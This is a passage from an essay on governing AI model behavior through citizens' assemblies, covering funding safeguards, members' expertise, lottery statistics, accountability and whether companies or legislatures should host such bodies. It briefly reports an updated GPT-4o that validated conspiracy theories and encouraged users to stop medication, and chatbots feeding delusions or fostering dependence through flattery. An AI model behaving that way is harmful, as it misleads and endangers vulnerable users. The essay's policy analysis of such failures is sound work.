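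Shevin and colleagues advise funders of civic technology to support "getting to scale" as well as early ideas. A permanent assembly needs the same patience from its donors, because paying salaries in year six is much less exciting than funding a first pilot.

### Safeguards

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year grants | A cut right after an unwelcome decision | A cut when the grant ends |
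| Separating the payer from whoever appoints members and staff | A payer choosing friendly people | Members avoiding decisions that might cost them the next grant |
| Published accounts | Secret donors and side payments | Influence that everyone can see |
| Reserves | A sudden stop in payments | A permanent stop |
| A bar on earmarking | A payer choosing the subjects | A payer shrinking the whole budget |

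The timing of a multi-year grant matters as much as its length. If Meta had to decide on its board's funding three years ahead, members could finish a difficult case without worrying about an upcoming renewal. Many of the members who had angered the company might have left by the time a cut took effect.

A ban on earmarked funding is particularly important for a body that chooses its own agenda. Suppose a developer offers the assembly $1 million for work on AI in schools. The subject is worthwhile, but staff would spend the year on it and have less time to study companion chatbots, which the developer might not want examined. The assembly should accept the money only if members can spend it on any subject.

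Published accounts should name the donors. American charities have to make their annual tax returns public, but most can remove donors' names from them, so an AI governance body would have to go further than the law requires.

A reserve of about $6 million would fund the assembly in the table for a year. During that time, members could finish their work and staff could look for a new funder instead of accepting whatever terms the old funder offered.

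### Which funding survives a hostile payer?

Funding that a manager can cancel at any time offers the least protection. Meta's irrevocable trust gave its Oversight Board more protection. The board was able to criticize the company's new content rules in 2025 and has funding through 2028. Such a trust can therefore keep a body running for a few years after a company changes its policy, though perhaps with fewer staff each year.

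A voluntary levy survives if one small member leaves, but AI has so few large developers that losing one could remove much of the assembly's income. If a developer that paid 40 percent of the levy withdrew, income would fall from about $6 million to $3.6 million. Staff, testing and the office would still cost $2.85 million, leaving $750,000 for meetings. Meeting for 12 weekends a year costs over $2.5 million, so the assembly could meet for only about three. A compulsory levy would prevent this, because a developer's new managers could not opt out.

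Governments can abolish a compulsory levy on developers too, but they have less reason to, because abolishing it saves the treasury nothing, whereas cutting a public budget line frees money for something else. A government that disliked the assembly's decisions could still abolish the levy if it had the votes.

An endowment held by independent trustees would be the hardest funding to cut off, because there would be no yearly payment for a new chief executive or government to stop. The trust deed should cover any developer's models, so that the body doesn't need its founder's permission to expand, as Meta's Oversight Board does. But permanent funding would also protect an assembly that had become useless, so the deed could require an outside evaluation every five years and let a court transfer the money to another public body if the assembly failed.

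## Can lay members keep up with experts, staff and new models?

An outside evaluator would have to ask whether an AI assembly's members understood what they were deciding. Most members would have little technical training and would depend on staff and experts who know far more. Developers would also keep changing the models while the members deliberated.

### What members learn

People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies*, a January 2026 synthesis of 66 studies from 24 countries, concludes that assemblies "reliably increase" their members' knowledge, skills and political efficacy (the belief that one can understand and influence politics). "Reliably" may be too strong, because People Powered promotes participatory democracy, wrote the synthesis partly for advocates, and required only three studies to support a finding.

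Two studies with stronger designs support the claim about knowledge but only part of the claim about efficacy. In Austria in 2024, the heiress Marlene Engelhorn let a privately organized assembly, the Good Council, decide how to give away €25 million. Its 50 members spent six weekends on wealth inequality. In *The Good Council*, Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) compared them with volunteers the lottery had not picked, to separate the effect of taking part from the traits of people who volunteer. The members learned a lot about how wealth is distributed, but their political efficacy did not measurably change. *The Effects of Participating in Government-Led Citizens’ Assemblies* used a similar lottery in Lisbon. Two full days in the assembly increased members' knowledge and their belief that their voice mattered, but not their confidence in their own competence.

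Lay members can learn from evidence sessions and still not know enough. The Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland*, a study by government researchers and academics, asked the assembly's members four multiple-choice questions on taxes and public finances. Before the evidence sessions, fewer than half answered each question correctly. Scores rose afterwards, but there was only one question that more than half the members answered correctly. Almost a year later, scores had fallen on three of the four. The members still knew more than the general public, and all but one thought they had learned something.

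Members of an AI assembly could do without many technical facts, but some matter a great deal. If they believed that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, they might order the developer to delete a false answer, even though the model does not work that way. Members of Frazier's council would get a three-month briefing, much more than the Scottish members had. But they would then serve for two years, and the Scottish members had forgotten a good deal within a year. The council would need refresher sessions, particularly because some of what its members had learned would be out of date.

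### How well members reason

Researchers in Scotland also coded recordings of the small-group discussions. Members gave a clearly linked reason for only 6 percent of their demands, and 97 percent of contributions mentioned no expert opinion. Members relied mostly on their own experience. Such experience is valuable on some questions, since a person who has called a crisis line knows things that an engineer doesn't, but it is little help in judging whether a filter works.

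Some of the weakness came from how staff ran the discussions. Facilitators asked for reasons 7 percent of the time at the in-person weekends and 19 percent of the time once the assembly moved online. The share of demands made without any reason fell from 41 to 26 percent, though most of the additional reasons were weak. Most of the facilitators the researchers interviewed also said organizers had stressed common ground so much that members seldom challenged one another.

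Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic in *How Deliberation Happens*. They studied 19 forums with a measure called the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants sort 20 to 40 statements about the subject by how much they agree with them, then rank a handful of policy options. The researchers calculate how closely each pair of participants matches on the statements and on the rankings. The index rises as the gap between the two figures shrinks.

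One of the forums was an Australian citizens' jury on a road through a rainforest. Suppose two jurors agreed almost completely about erosion, tourism and conservation, with a correlation of 0.9, but ranked the options for the road in nearly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.7. The gap of 1.6 suggests that at least one of them hadn't worked out what their own views implied. Two jurors with correlations of −0.6 on both would have no gap, because their different views explain their different rankings, so jurors can score well on the index without agreeing.

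The index rose during deliberation in the vast majority of the forums. Group building, in which participants establish how they will work together before they start on the subject, helped most. Without it, complex subjects were harder to handle, and the prospect of directly influencing policy may have made reasoning worse. An assembly with binding power over model behavior would have both a complex subject and direct influence, so it should probably not skip group building to save time. However, the index measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a group that shared a false belief about how models work could still score well.

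*Measuring Epistemic Deliberation on Polarized Issues* compares debates on abortion in Ireland's citizens' assembly and in a parliamentary committee, and finds that the assembly's members showed a more complex grasp of the subject. The finding may not apply to the staff who write model specifications and would otherwise make the decisions, because they don't have to score points against one another as politicians in a committee do. No study here compares lay members with those staff.

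### How staff and experts steer an assembly

Members start with little knowledge, so whoever teaches them has a lot of influence. *Citizens Climate Assemblies* (2021), from CAST, a British research center on climate and society, concludes that no method simply reveals what citizens want, because recommendations also depend on what experts and organizers contribute.

In recordings from the Scottish Government study, facilitators, who should be neutral, took a position 15 percent of the time and introduced a new idea 31 percent of the time. The choice of speakers may have mattered even more. During the weekend on taxation, members' opinions shifted sharply towards higher taxes, and members later rated expert presentations as the activity that had done most to change their minds. A member of the group overseeing the assembly worried that it had heard too narrow a range of ideas, and observers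 noted few conservative perspectives. The study can't show whether the shift came from what members learned, the choice of speakers, or both.

The problem would be worse for AI, because many of the people who know most about a model work for its developer.

Organizers have tried several remedies:

- **Members choose witnesses.** The Paris group that wrote the homelessness bill did this after some months of learning. Members who don't yet know the field may simply pick the most famous names, so the timing matters.
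- **Members add evidence and narrow the question.** For Ostbelgien's assembly on integrating immigrants, parliament's administration wrote the information sheet, but members could post documents they had found themselves. The Citizens' Council thought the topic too broad and deliberately left it to the assembly to narrow it.
- **Independent guarantors.** France appointed three people to watch over the fairness of its climate convention. One of them, the filmmaker Cyril Dion, was a climate campaigner who later started a petition in defense of the convention's proposals, so a guarantor's independence from the host does not make him neutral on the subject.
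- **Researchers in the room.** In Scotland, the research team gave organizers feedback between weekends. Facilitators then asked for reasons more often, possibly because of it.

Scotland's assembly had a very broad remit, and members struggled because they couldn't tell which evidence they would need later. A narrower question, the second remedy, is easier to learn about, but it gives more power to whoever narrows it. Letting members narrow the question after a first round of evidence, as in Ostbelgien, seems a reasonable compromise.

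AI tools could make members less dependent on staff. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, suggests plain-language summaries, fact-checking during sessions and explanations adapted to each person's background. He also warns that summaries tend to leave out uncommon views, and that members who get different explanations may argue from different facts. An assembly on AI also risks being briefed by a product of the company it supervises, as it would be if it used ChatGPT to explain OpenAI's rules.

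### The integration assembly's calendar

Careful deliberation takes time, and so does everything around it. *You can never do enough for integration* gives most of the dates for the Ostbelgien assembly:

- **May 2022:** The Citizens' Council calls for topics.
- **January 21, 2023:** The Council chooses integration.
- **April to June 2023:** The assembly's 28 members meet for five sessions.
- **June 21, 2023:** They hand their recommendations to parliament.
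- **November 8, 2023:** Parliament publishes its reply.
- **February 2025:** A draft report on implementation follows.

Parliament's reply came almost 42 weeks after the Council chose the topic. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the research group Epoch AI found in 2026 that the lead on its index of model capability had changed 17 times since February 2024. The median leader held the lead for about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about six times between choosing a topic and getting a reply, and about 15 times before the implementation report.

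The comparison makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because the index measures what models can do, not how they behave. A rule on talking to suicidal users doesn't become obsolete when a competitor's model gets better at mathematics. But new capabilities can raise new questions. For example, members who had written rules for a chatbot in 2024 would have had little guidance to offer on an agent that spends a user's money.

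Ostbelgien's deliberation sessions also lasted less than three months, while choosing a topic took eight months and the reply took more than four. An AI assembly could save much more time by keeping a list of topics ready and giving the company a month to reply than by shortening its own discussions.

### Designs for a faster subject

| Design | Tried elsewhere | Status for public bodies on AI behavior |
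|---|---|---|
| Durable principles with delegated detail | Yes, in ordinary lawmaking | Proposed |
| Overlapping terms | Yes, in Ostbelgien's Citizens' Council | Proposed |
| Review triggered by a new model | No clear precedent in the citizens' councils | Proposed |
| Emergency powers that expire | Yes, by national governments | Proposed |
| Collected user reports | Yes, for vaccines and in a study of a hospital AI tool | Proposed; no public system in mainstream use |

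Legislatures often write a general rule and let a ministry fill in the details and update them without a new law. An assembly could similarly decide that a chatbot must not foster emotional dependence and leave the wording of the system prompt to engineers. The risk is that engineers would settle the dispute when they work out the details. Members could reduce this risk by attaching test conversations to each principle and stating which answers they would accept. Engineers could then change their methods for every new model, but would have to return to the members if the answers changed.

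Overlapping terms help a group retain knowledge when members leave. If a third of the seats changed every eight months, each member would serve two years, and two-thirds of the group would always have some experience. New members would still need training every eight months. Experienced members might also dominate newer ones, as the most talkative members dominated others in some of the Scottish groups.

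If each new model is to trigger a review, somebody has to define "new". In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, without changing its name. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) recount in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the updated model validated conspiracy theories and encouraged users to stop taking their medication. Reviews triggered only by product launches would have missed this update, but reviewing every update would give members too much work, since Ostbelgien's Council could follow up on only about one assembly a year. Staff could instead run the members' test conversations after every update and call a review only if the answers had changed by more than an agreed amount.

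OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update after about a week, sooner than any assembly could have met. Staff therefore need emergency powers that expire, but whoever holds such powers can often renew them. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times before it ended in November 2017. At an AI company, the members rather than the executives should decide whether to extend emergency powers.

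### User reports as evidence

OpenAI noticed the problem with GPT-4o largely because so many users complained on social media. Dai and colleagues point out that relying on such complaints works only for faults that make popular posts. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT seemed to feed "spiritual delusions", and the company took no comparable public action.

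Their alternative is aggregated individual reporting. People report specific experiences with one AI system, and an administrator combines the reports over time to look for patterns. Certain patterns lead to action, such as an investigation or a return to the previous version. Relatives can report too, so a woman could write that a chatbot has been telling her partner for two weeks that he is a "chosen one", even if he sees nothing wrong with it.

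Combining the reports is essential. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to banks, which must answer them, but it concentrates on resolving individual complaints. The US vaccine reporting system looks for side effects that appear more often than expected. Analyzing its reports helped establish that the risk of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was concentrated in younger men.

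Reports can mislead because some people complain more readily than others. Suppose teenagers make up 10 percent of a chatbot's users but send 30 percent of the reports about emotional dependence, three times their share. If the administrator assumes that affected teenagers are at most twice as likely to report as the average affected user, then teenagers must have the problem at least 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 times as often as users in general. If they might be three times as likely to report, that difference alone could explain the extra reports. One method that Dai and colleagues discuss relies on this kind of assumption. Organized groups could also flood the system with false reports.

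The idea has had some success with algorithms. Between 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, collected reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching, and found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of them. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. FairFare, which gathers data on the pay of ride-hailing drivers, helped drivers organize and influenced legislation.

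Such reports would give an AI assembly a constant source of evidence that doesn't depend on what the company chooses to present. Members could decide in advance how many reports of one kind should trigger a review. The assembly would also be well suited to run the reporting system, since a developer can ignore or hide what it finds, and independent projects often close for lack of money. But the developer would still hold the chat logs, which staff would need to find out how many users had the same experience and never reported it.

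## Who gives the members their authority, and to whom do they answer?

Even well-informed members need some right to decide for everyone else. An elected politician gets that right from voters, who can also vote her out. Members picked by lottery have no voters, and political theorists disagree about what else could give them authority and hold them accountable.

### Equal chances

Landemore defends the lottery in her 2020 book *Open Democracy*. She argues that elections give people equal votes but very unequal chances of holding office, because voters pick candidates who stand out through money, fame, confidence or a party's backing. A lottery gives everyone the same chance. She thinks this equal access makes the members democratic representatives, especially if they rotate often. She treats their authorization as a separate matter. A majority could authorize them by approving the whole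 system, for instance in a referendum on a constitution that includes the assembly.

If an American assembly replaced its 100 members every year, each of the country's roughly 270 million adults would have an equal but tiny chance of serving, about 1 in 45,000 over 60 years. The argument from equal chances is therefore stronger for a country with hundreds of assemblies than for a single body on AI. An assembly convened by OpenAI would also lack the majority's approval, because the company alone would have decided to create it.

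### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont gives the best-known reply in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Suppose 40 percent of the public thinks a chatbot should keep talking to a suicidal adult. An assembly starts with the same split, spends four weekends with clinicians, and ends with 70 percent in favor. The members' opinions no longer match the public's because they have learned things other people haven't. Someone outside the assembly can't tell whether he would have changed his mind too or stayed with the other 30 percent. If the decision binds him anyway, he has to obey people he did not choose and can't remove, which Lafont calls blind deference.

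Lafont's objection becomes stronger the more the members learn, but if they learned nothing, a poll would have done just as well. She still wants assemblies to inform and provoke public debate, though not to replace it.

Defenders of assemblies reply that people already defer to juries and judges. But judges apply laws that voters can change through parliament, while a binding assembly would write the rules itself. The political scientists Mark Warren and John Gastil offer a more persuasive reply. They suggest that voters can use an assembly as a trusted guide, like a well-informed friend with nothing to gain. The voters then make the final decision in a referendum.

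Voters in British Columbia and Ireland clearly did not defer blindly to the citizens' bodies whose proposals they voted on. In 2005, 57.7 percent of British Columbia's voters supported a new voting system recommended by an assembly of randomly selected citizens, just short of the required 60 percent. In a second referendum four years later, support fell to 39 percent. In Ireland, a convention made up mostly of randomly selected citizens proposed both same-sex marriage and a lower minimum age for presidential candidates. On the same day in 2015, voters approved same-sex marriage and 73 percent voted against lowering the age.

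One Project also reserves referendums for ratifying what deliberative bodies have worked out. Such votes would suit a few major principles for a model, or the assembly's founding rules. Few users would vote on every revision of a specification, judging by the turnout in Facebook's referendums.

### What elections add

Elections give members a reason to explain themselves, because voters can vote them out. But this threat is often weak. In most election years, more than 90 percent of US House members who run again win.

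Candidates also need money and supporters, and AI companies have plenty of money. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes the New York politician Alex Bores as a top target of the AI industry in his failed campaign for Congress. He may have lost for other reasons, but the industry would have similar reasons to get involved in elections to a council with power over chatbots. Choosing members by lottery would leave no campaigns to finance, but companies could still try to influence members after they were seated, and voters would have no way to remove those members.

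### What a lottery can guarantee

If a share *p* of the public holds a view, the share among *n* randomly selected members will typically differ from *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), the standard error. For a view held by half the public and an assembly of 100, this is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Between 45 and 55 members would hold the view in about 73 percent of lotteries, and between 40 and 60 would in about 96 percent.

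That is accurate enough to show roughly what the public thinks, but not to settle a close question. If 55 percent of the public favors a rule, there is a 13 percent chance that fewer than 50 of the 100 members favor it when they arrive. Requiring a large majority for new rules makes it less likely that a rule passes because of an unlucky draw, though it also favors existing rules.

A random draw can leave small groups out entirely. If 100 members are drawn, a group forming 2 percent of the population has a 13 percent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of getting no member and a 27 percent chance of getting exactly one, who may then have to speak for the whole group.

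| Members | Standard error for a view held by half the public | Chance that a 2% group has no member |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10.2 points | 62% |
| 100 | 5 points | 13% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | Almost zero |

Stratification, or setting quotas for traits such as age and education, can guarantee two of 100 seats to a group that makes up 2 percent of the population. It also makes the assembly's opinions match the public's more closely if the trait predicts those opinions. Suppose 80 percent of younger people and 20 percent of older people favor a rule, and each group is half the population. With 50 seats for each group, the standard error of the assembly's support for the rule falls from 5 points to √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points. If support is 60 percent in one group and 40 percent in the other, the quota barely helps, reducing the error only to 4.9 points.

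Organizers also can't set a quota for every combination of traits. Two sexes, four age groups, five regions and three levels of education make 120 combinations, more than the assembly has seats. Organizers therefore usually match the totals for each trait and accept that some combinations will be missing. The choice of quotas reflects somebody's judgment about which differences matter. For a chatbot, trust in technology companies may matter more than region.

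### People who decline

These calculations assume that everyone accepts the invitation. In practice most people don't, as the organizers of the Swiss assembly on AI found.

Suppose half the public distrusts AI companies, and 4 percent of those people accept an invitation to join an assembly, compared with 2 percent of everyone else. Two-thirds of the volunteers will then distrust the companies, so a 100-member assembly drawn from them will have about 67 members who do, instead of 50. Inviting more people or adding seats wouldn't correct this. Neither would quotas for age and education if, within each group, distrustful people were still twice as likely to accept. Organizers can ask volunteers about their trust and set a quota for it, as the Swiss organizers did for political views, but they can't do this for every attitude that affects whether people volunteer.

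Low acceptance also weakens Landemore's argument from equal chances. If 700 volunteers have degrees and 300 don't, and each group gets 50 seats, a graduate's chance of selection is 7 percent and a non-graduate's is 17 percent. In 2021, Bailey Flanigan, Paul Gölz and colleagues published a method that makes volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow, but people who don't respond to the invitation still have no chance of selection.

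Good pay, child care and paid leave would persuade more people to accept. Compulsory service, like jury duty, would bring in the most people, but a company can't compel its users to serve.

### Would everyone else accept the decision?

*Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition* (Pilet, Bol and colleagues, 2023) surveyed representative samples in 15 Western European countries about assemblies in general and about their use for European integration, social benefits and immigration. Support was highest among people with less education, little confidence in their own political competence and a dislike of elites. Supporters of opposition parties were also more favourable than others.

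This is encouraging because the people whom elected politics serves badly seem most open to an alternative. But support partly depended on which policy respondents expected the assembly to choose. People who haven't taken part may therefore reject results they dislike, according to People Powered's summary of the work by Pilet and colleagues. An assembly most needs authority with those people, because people who already wanted a rule don't have to be persuaded to accept it.

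Politicians are warier. *Sortition, its advocates and its critics*, by Jacquet and two colleagues, reports that members of parliament largely oppose giving bodies chosen by lottery more than a consultative role. Left-wing members were more open to assemblies that mix elected politicians with people chosen by lottery. Politicians have an obvious interest in limiting these bodies' power, but an AI assembly that needs a law would need their votes.

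These surveys concern governments. People might judge an assembly less favorably if an AI company set it up and paid for it, or more favorably if the alternative were a decision by the company's staff.

### The 66 percent figure

One Project cites a Blue Rose Research poll as showing 66 percent support for citizen panels on AI. The poll would be good evidence for an AI assembly if it were available. The same figure appears in *I helped build Facebook and saw it go wrong* (Rosenstein, 2026), a March commentary by One Project's founder, so the two citations are not independent. Neither gives the question, the number of respondents or the date of the survey.

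Both also say that 79 percent of people worry that the government has no plan for job losses caused by AI. That figure appears in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), which attributes it to a survey of 6,594 people on March 11. But neither that report nor Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) has a question about citizen panels. Rosenstein writes that the 66 percent holds across Trump, Biden and swing voters, whereas both reports compare Trump, Harris and swing voters. The 66 percent figure may come from an unpublished survey. Without seeing the question, we can't tell how many Americans want such a panel, let alone how many would obey one.

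Small changes in wording can make a proposal sound much better. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) accuses Blue Rose of offering loaded choices in its report on affordability and of testing messages for Democrats. ITIF is a think tank funded partly by technology companies, but Blue Rose's report does end by measuring which videos increase support for Democrats.

In a better-documented result, 69 percent of 5,008 respondents agreed that decisions about AI should not be left to a small group of private technology companies. Someone could agree and still want Congress or a regulator to decide. When Blue Rose Research asked whom people trusted to protect communities from the effects of data centers, government agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency ranked highest, but citizen panels weren't among the options.

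In September 2026, a poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organization launched by Bores found that voters in both parties wanted the American public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future. Few voters were likely to choose the billionaires. Gold reports that AI came last on a list of 13 issues the voters cared about, so many people who like the idea of a public body might never hear what it had decided.

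### Holding members to account

In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, political scientist Henry Farrell draws on Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation*. He argues that a group resembling the public can give information about what the public thinks, but that resemblance alone doesn't authorize the group to act for other people or make it answer to them afterwards. If OpenAI convened such a group and people hated its conclusions, the group would probably have disbanded before anyone could complain.

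A standing body would at least still exist after making its decisions. But voters couldn't remove its members, so it would need other ways to hold them accountable.

The members could publish their reasons for each rule, the evidence they relied on and the minority's objections. Someone who opposed a rule on how a model responds to suicidal users could then check whether the members had considered his argument. The members should approve the text themselves, because members of Scotland's assembly seldom gave clear reasons for their demands, and staff could easily invent better ones afterwards.

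Outsiders should be able to watch the expert hearings and read the briefing papers. If each member's vote were published, the public could see who had supported a rule, but companies would also know whom to lobby and angry users whom to threaten. Because members never ran for office, it seems better to publish only the vote totals.

Users could petition to recall a member, but only for misconduct, such as taking money from a developer, and the developer shouldn't be the judge. Members make no campaign promises that they could be recalled for breaking, and if users could remove them for an unpopular vote, well-organized groups would soon decide who stayed. It makes more sense to let people who object to a rule challenge the rule itself. In Switzerland, 50,000 signatures within 100 days force a national vote on a new federal law. A petition against an AI rule could similarly force a referendum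 or a new assembly.

**Audit.** Ancient Athens filled most public offices by lottery, but it screened people before they took office and examined their accounts and conduct when they left. Officials who had abused their position could be fined or prosecuted. An outside auditor could check an AI assembly's lottery, payments, gifts and contacts with lobbyists. These checks would catch corruption, but not an honest mistake about how a model works.

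A second, separately drawn panel could review a rule before it takes effect. In the earlier example, where 55 percent of the public favors a rule, the chance that supporters are a minority in both panels is 0.13², or a little under 2 percent. This holds only if the panels' errors are independent. If distrustful people are more likely to accept both invitations, or the same staff brief both panels, the second will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. The second panel should therefore have its own organizers and witnesses.

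These methods let the public examine the members' work and sometimes reverse it. But unlike the prospect of losing an election, they don't give members a strong personal reason to care what the public thinks. That may be an advantage on questions where the public is wrong or cruel.

### Farrell and Han's organized publics

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and the political scientist Hahrie Han make the main case against the focus on sortition. They object that its advocates want democracy without politics. In their view, people mostly form their opinions and gain power through groups such as parties, unions, churches and campaigns. Members have interests at stake and learn to compromise because they will have to deal with one another again, while a hundred strangers who put their interests aside for a few weekends develop no such ties.

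Farrell and Han use the word "public" for a group that forms around a shared problem. Their first example is the dispute over an algorithm that allocates kidneys to American transplant patients. Doctors and scientists dominated at first, but had to make room for patients and donor families. The groups disagreed about what was fair and took a decade to reach a compromise that most could accept.

The other example is ISAIAH, a multi-faith organization in Minnesota whose members include churches, Muslim groups and child-care providers. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some members were furious and others approved. Their leaders, who had met regularly for years, kept the coalition together. The following year, ISAIAH helped win a large package of social legislation from a state senate with a one-vote majority.

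An AI assembly has no organized constituency behind it. If a company ignored the assembly's rule on how a model should respond to suicidal users, the members could complain, but they couldn't call a strike or deliver votes. An organization of bereaved families and clinicians could campaign for years and embarrass politicians who did nothing. Its leaders would also answer to its members, who could replace them or leave.

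Farrell suspects that sortition appeals to AI companies partly because it requires so little of them. He points out that OpenAI's Democratic Inputs program sought public views on awkward questions such as how a model should discuss public figures, but not on who decides when to release a model or who gets the money. He also thinks that many of the people involved are sincere, and that engineers find it natural to represent a large population by a small, imperfect sample.

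Farrell and Han's examples are less favorable to organized groups than they first appear. The kidney dispute took ten years, which is far too long to wait for a rule on an AI model. The patients and doctors also had a permanent national transplant network to argue with, and it ran public consultations and could adopt the result. That supports a standing body for AI, though perhaps one with seats for the groups concerned. Farrell and Han cite France's assemblies as evidence that sortition fails, but Ireland's experience was much better. They accept that citizens' assemblies can play a secondary role, and that longer-running ones would plausibly do better because their members would develop lasting common interests.

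Organized groups can also fail to represent the people affected by AI. Artists and bereaved parents have formed groups to make demands of AI companies, but lonely people who depend on flattering chatbots are unlikely to organize. And AI companies can fund groups that claim to speak for users. A standing body could let organized groups propose subjects, question witnesses and appeal decisions, while leaving the vote to members chosen by lottery. The groups would keep watching the members after each decision, and people who belong to no group would have some chance of a seat.

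## Should companies or legislatures host the body?

Unlike a union or a church, a body chosen by lottery has no membership to mobilize, so it depends heavily on its host. For a body that governs AI behavior, the main candidate hosts are the company that trains a model and a legislature that can regulate it.

### The case for a company

A company can put a rule into practice itself. Suppose members decide that a chatbot should keep talking to a suicidal adult after giving him a crisis line number. Engineers could train a trial version on the members' text and let the members question it at their next meeting. If it repeated the number in every reply, the members could reword the rule and try again. A legislature could order a company to change its model, but it would have difficulty getting members and engineers to work together this way.

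The Paris assembly supports this argument, even though a city hosted it. Its members wrote their homelessness bill with the officials who would have to carry it out. For a rule about a chatbot, that job would fall to the developer's engineers. Some city departments had doubted that ordinary people could improve on the work of experienced civil servants. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues), Chwalisz reports that the quality of the members' work has begun to change how departments approach their own. Her source is the official who ran the assembly, so his account may be generous.

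Companies can also act faster than legislatures. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, but the Act did not enter into force until August 2024, and ChatGPT was released in the meantime. A developer can revise its model specification in a day and apply the revision in every country where it operates, including those with no AI law.

Finally, a company doesn't have to share the views of the party in power. A new government could replace a public assembly's secretariat after one election, but it has no direct control over a council inside OpenAI or Anthropic, though it can still pressure the company. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and in October 2026 the company was asking a federal appeals court to rehear its challenge, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

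### The case for a legislature

A law applies to every developer in its territory, including those least likely to invite supervision, whereas a council inside one company cannot change a competitor's product. China's rules on chatbots that build emotional relationships with users, in force since July 2026, affected several companies at once. They prohibit designs that foster dependence and ban virtual intimate relationships for minors. Rzeczpospolita's *Koniec z miłością do chatbota?* ("The end of love for a chatbot?") reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent switched off personalized characters in their general chatbots, while some companion apps introduced age checks and one closed.

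A law also gives people access to the courts. Meta's Oversight Board can't make the company answer its questions, but a judge can order a company to hand over documents. A company can also appeal if it thinks a regulator has misread the law.

The members would also be independent of the firm they judge, which would not pay them, employ their staff or choose their experts. Politicians would control the money instead, but they have much less to lose from a strict rule against flattery than the maker of a flattering chatbot does. They do, however, have a stake in what chatbots tell voters about them.

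### Chwalisz's question

At a conference in Brussels, Chwalisz asked whether a deliberative process can be genuine democratic oversight if the organization it is meant to govern commissioned it. The alternative, she suggested, is that such processes are a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* records her three criticisms of the processes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have run:

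- The companies set the agenda, so key questions are often off the table.
- The results are only advisory.
- The methods fall short of democratic standards. Chwalisz mentions digital-only formats, narrow samples, the exclusion of people who know little about AI, and unclear impact.

A company could fix its methods with more money and care. The host's control of the agenda and the body's lack of binding power are harder to fix, but governments have these problems too. Ostbelgien's parliament can reject every recommendation, and the mayor of Paris gave the city's assembly a list of subjects for its bill. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell names both President Macron and the AI companies as hosts that may find it convenient to ignore an assembly's conclusions.

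Still, a parliament has to face voters, while a company can close a council whose questions it dislikes. A company-hosted process could count as oversight if the company gave up the power to dissolve the body and choose its topics, but no AI developer has done this for a body of citizens. Chwalisz calls the companies' experiments important building blocks, though not the final form of democratic governance.

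### Trump's order on "woke AI"

The main danger of a public host is that the government will start dictating what models say. On July 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles (*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Federal Register, 2025). "Truth-seeking" requires a model to prioritize accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids it to manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can easily see them.

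Some of the order's complaints concern real faults, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. But DEI is the only dogma it names, and its description of DEI includes the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that accurately explained research on unconscious bias could meet the first principle and still be accused of breaking the second. Government officials would decide which principle mattered more.

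In the order, Trump accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to private customers. But a developer that doesn't want to maintain two versions may change the one everybody uses. Frazier hopes his council's constitutions would spread the same way. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, told The American Bazaar that developers would change their speech to meet "the political requirements of the moment".

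Agencies have applied the order unevenly. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House budget office (OMB) told them to put both principles into new contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then produced three versions of its own contract clause. The last, issued on September 28, 2026, replaces the principles with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

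The GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time, as FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that officials could declare some content ideological and then refuse to work with the model's developer.

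The GSA's clause took effect on October 19. A day later, the Pentagon took the opposite approach, issuing a memo that required compliance with the president's principles and supplied contract templates for enforcing them (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an answer appears to break the principles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

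The order gives the public no role in interpreting the two principles. An assembly could improve on this, but a government could also use one to legitimize its own interpretation. For example, a president could ask an assembly to define "ideological content", let his officials choose the experts, and present the answer as the will of the people.

### China's content rules

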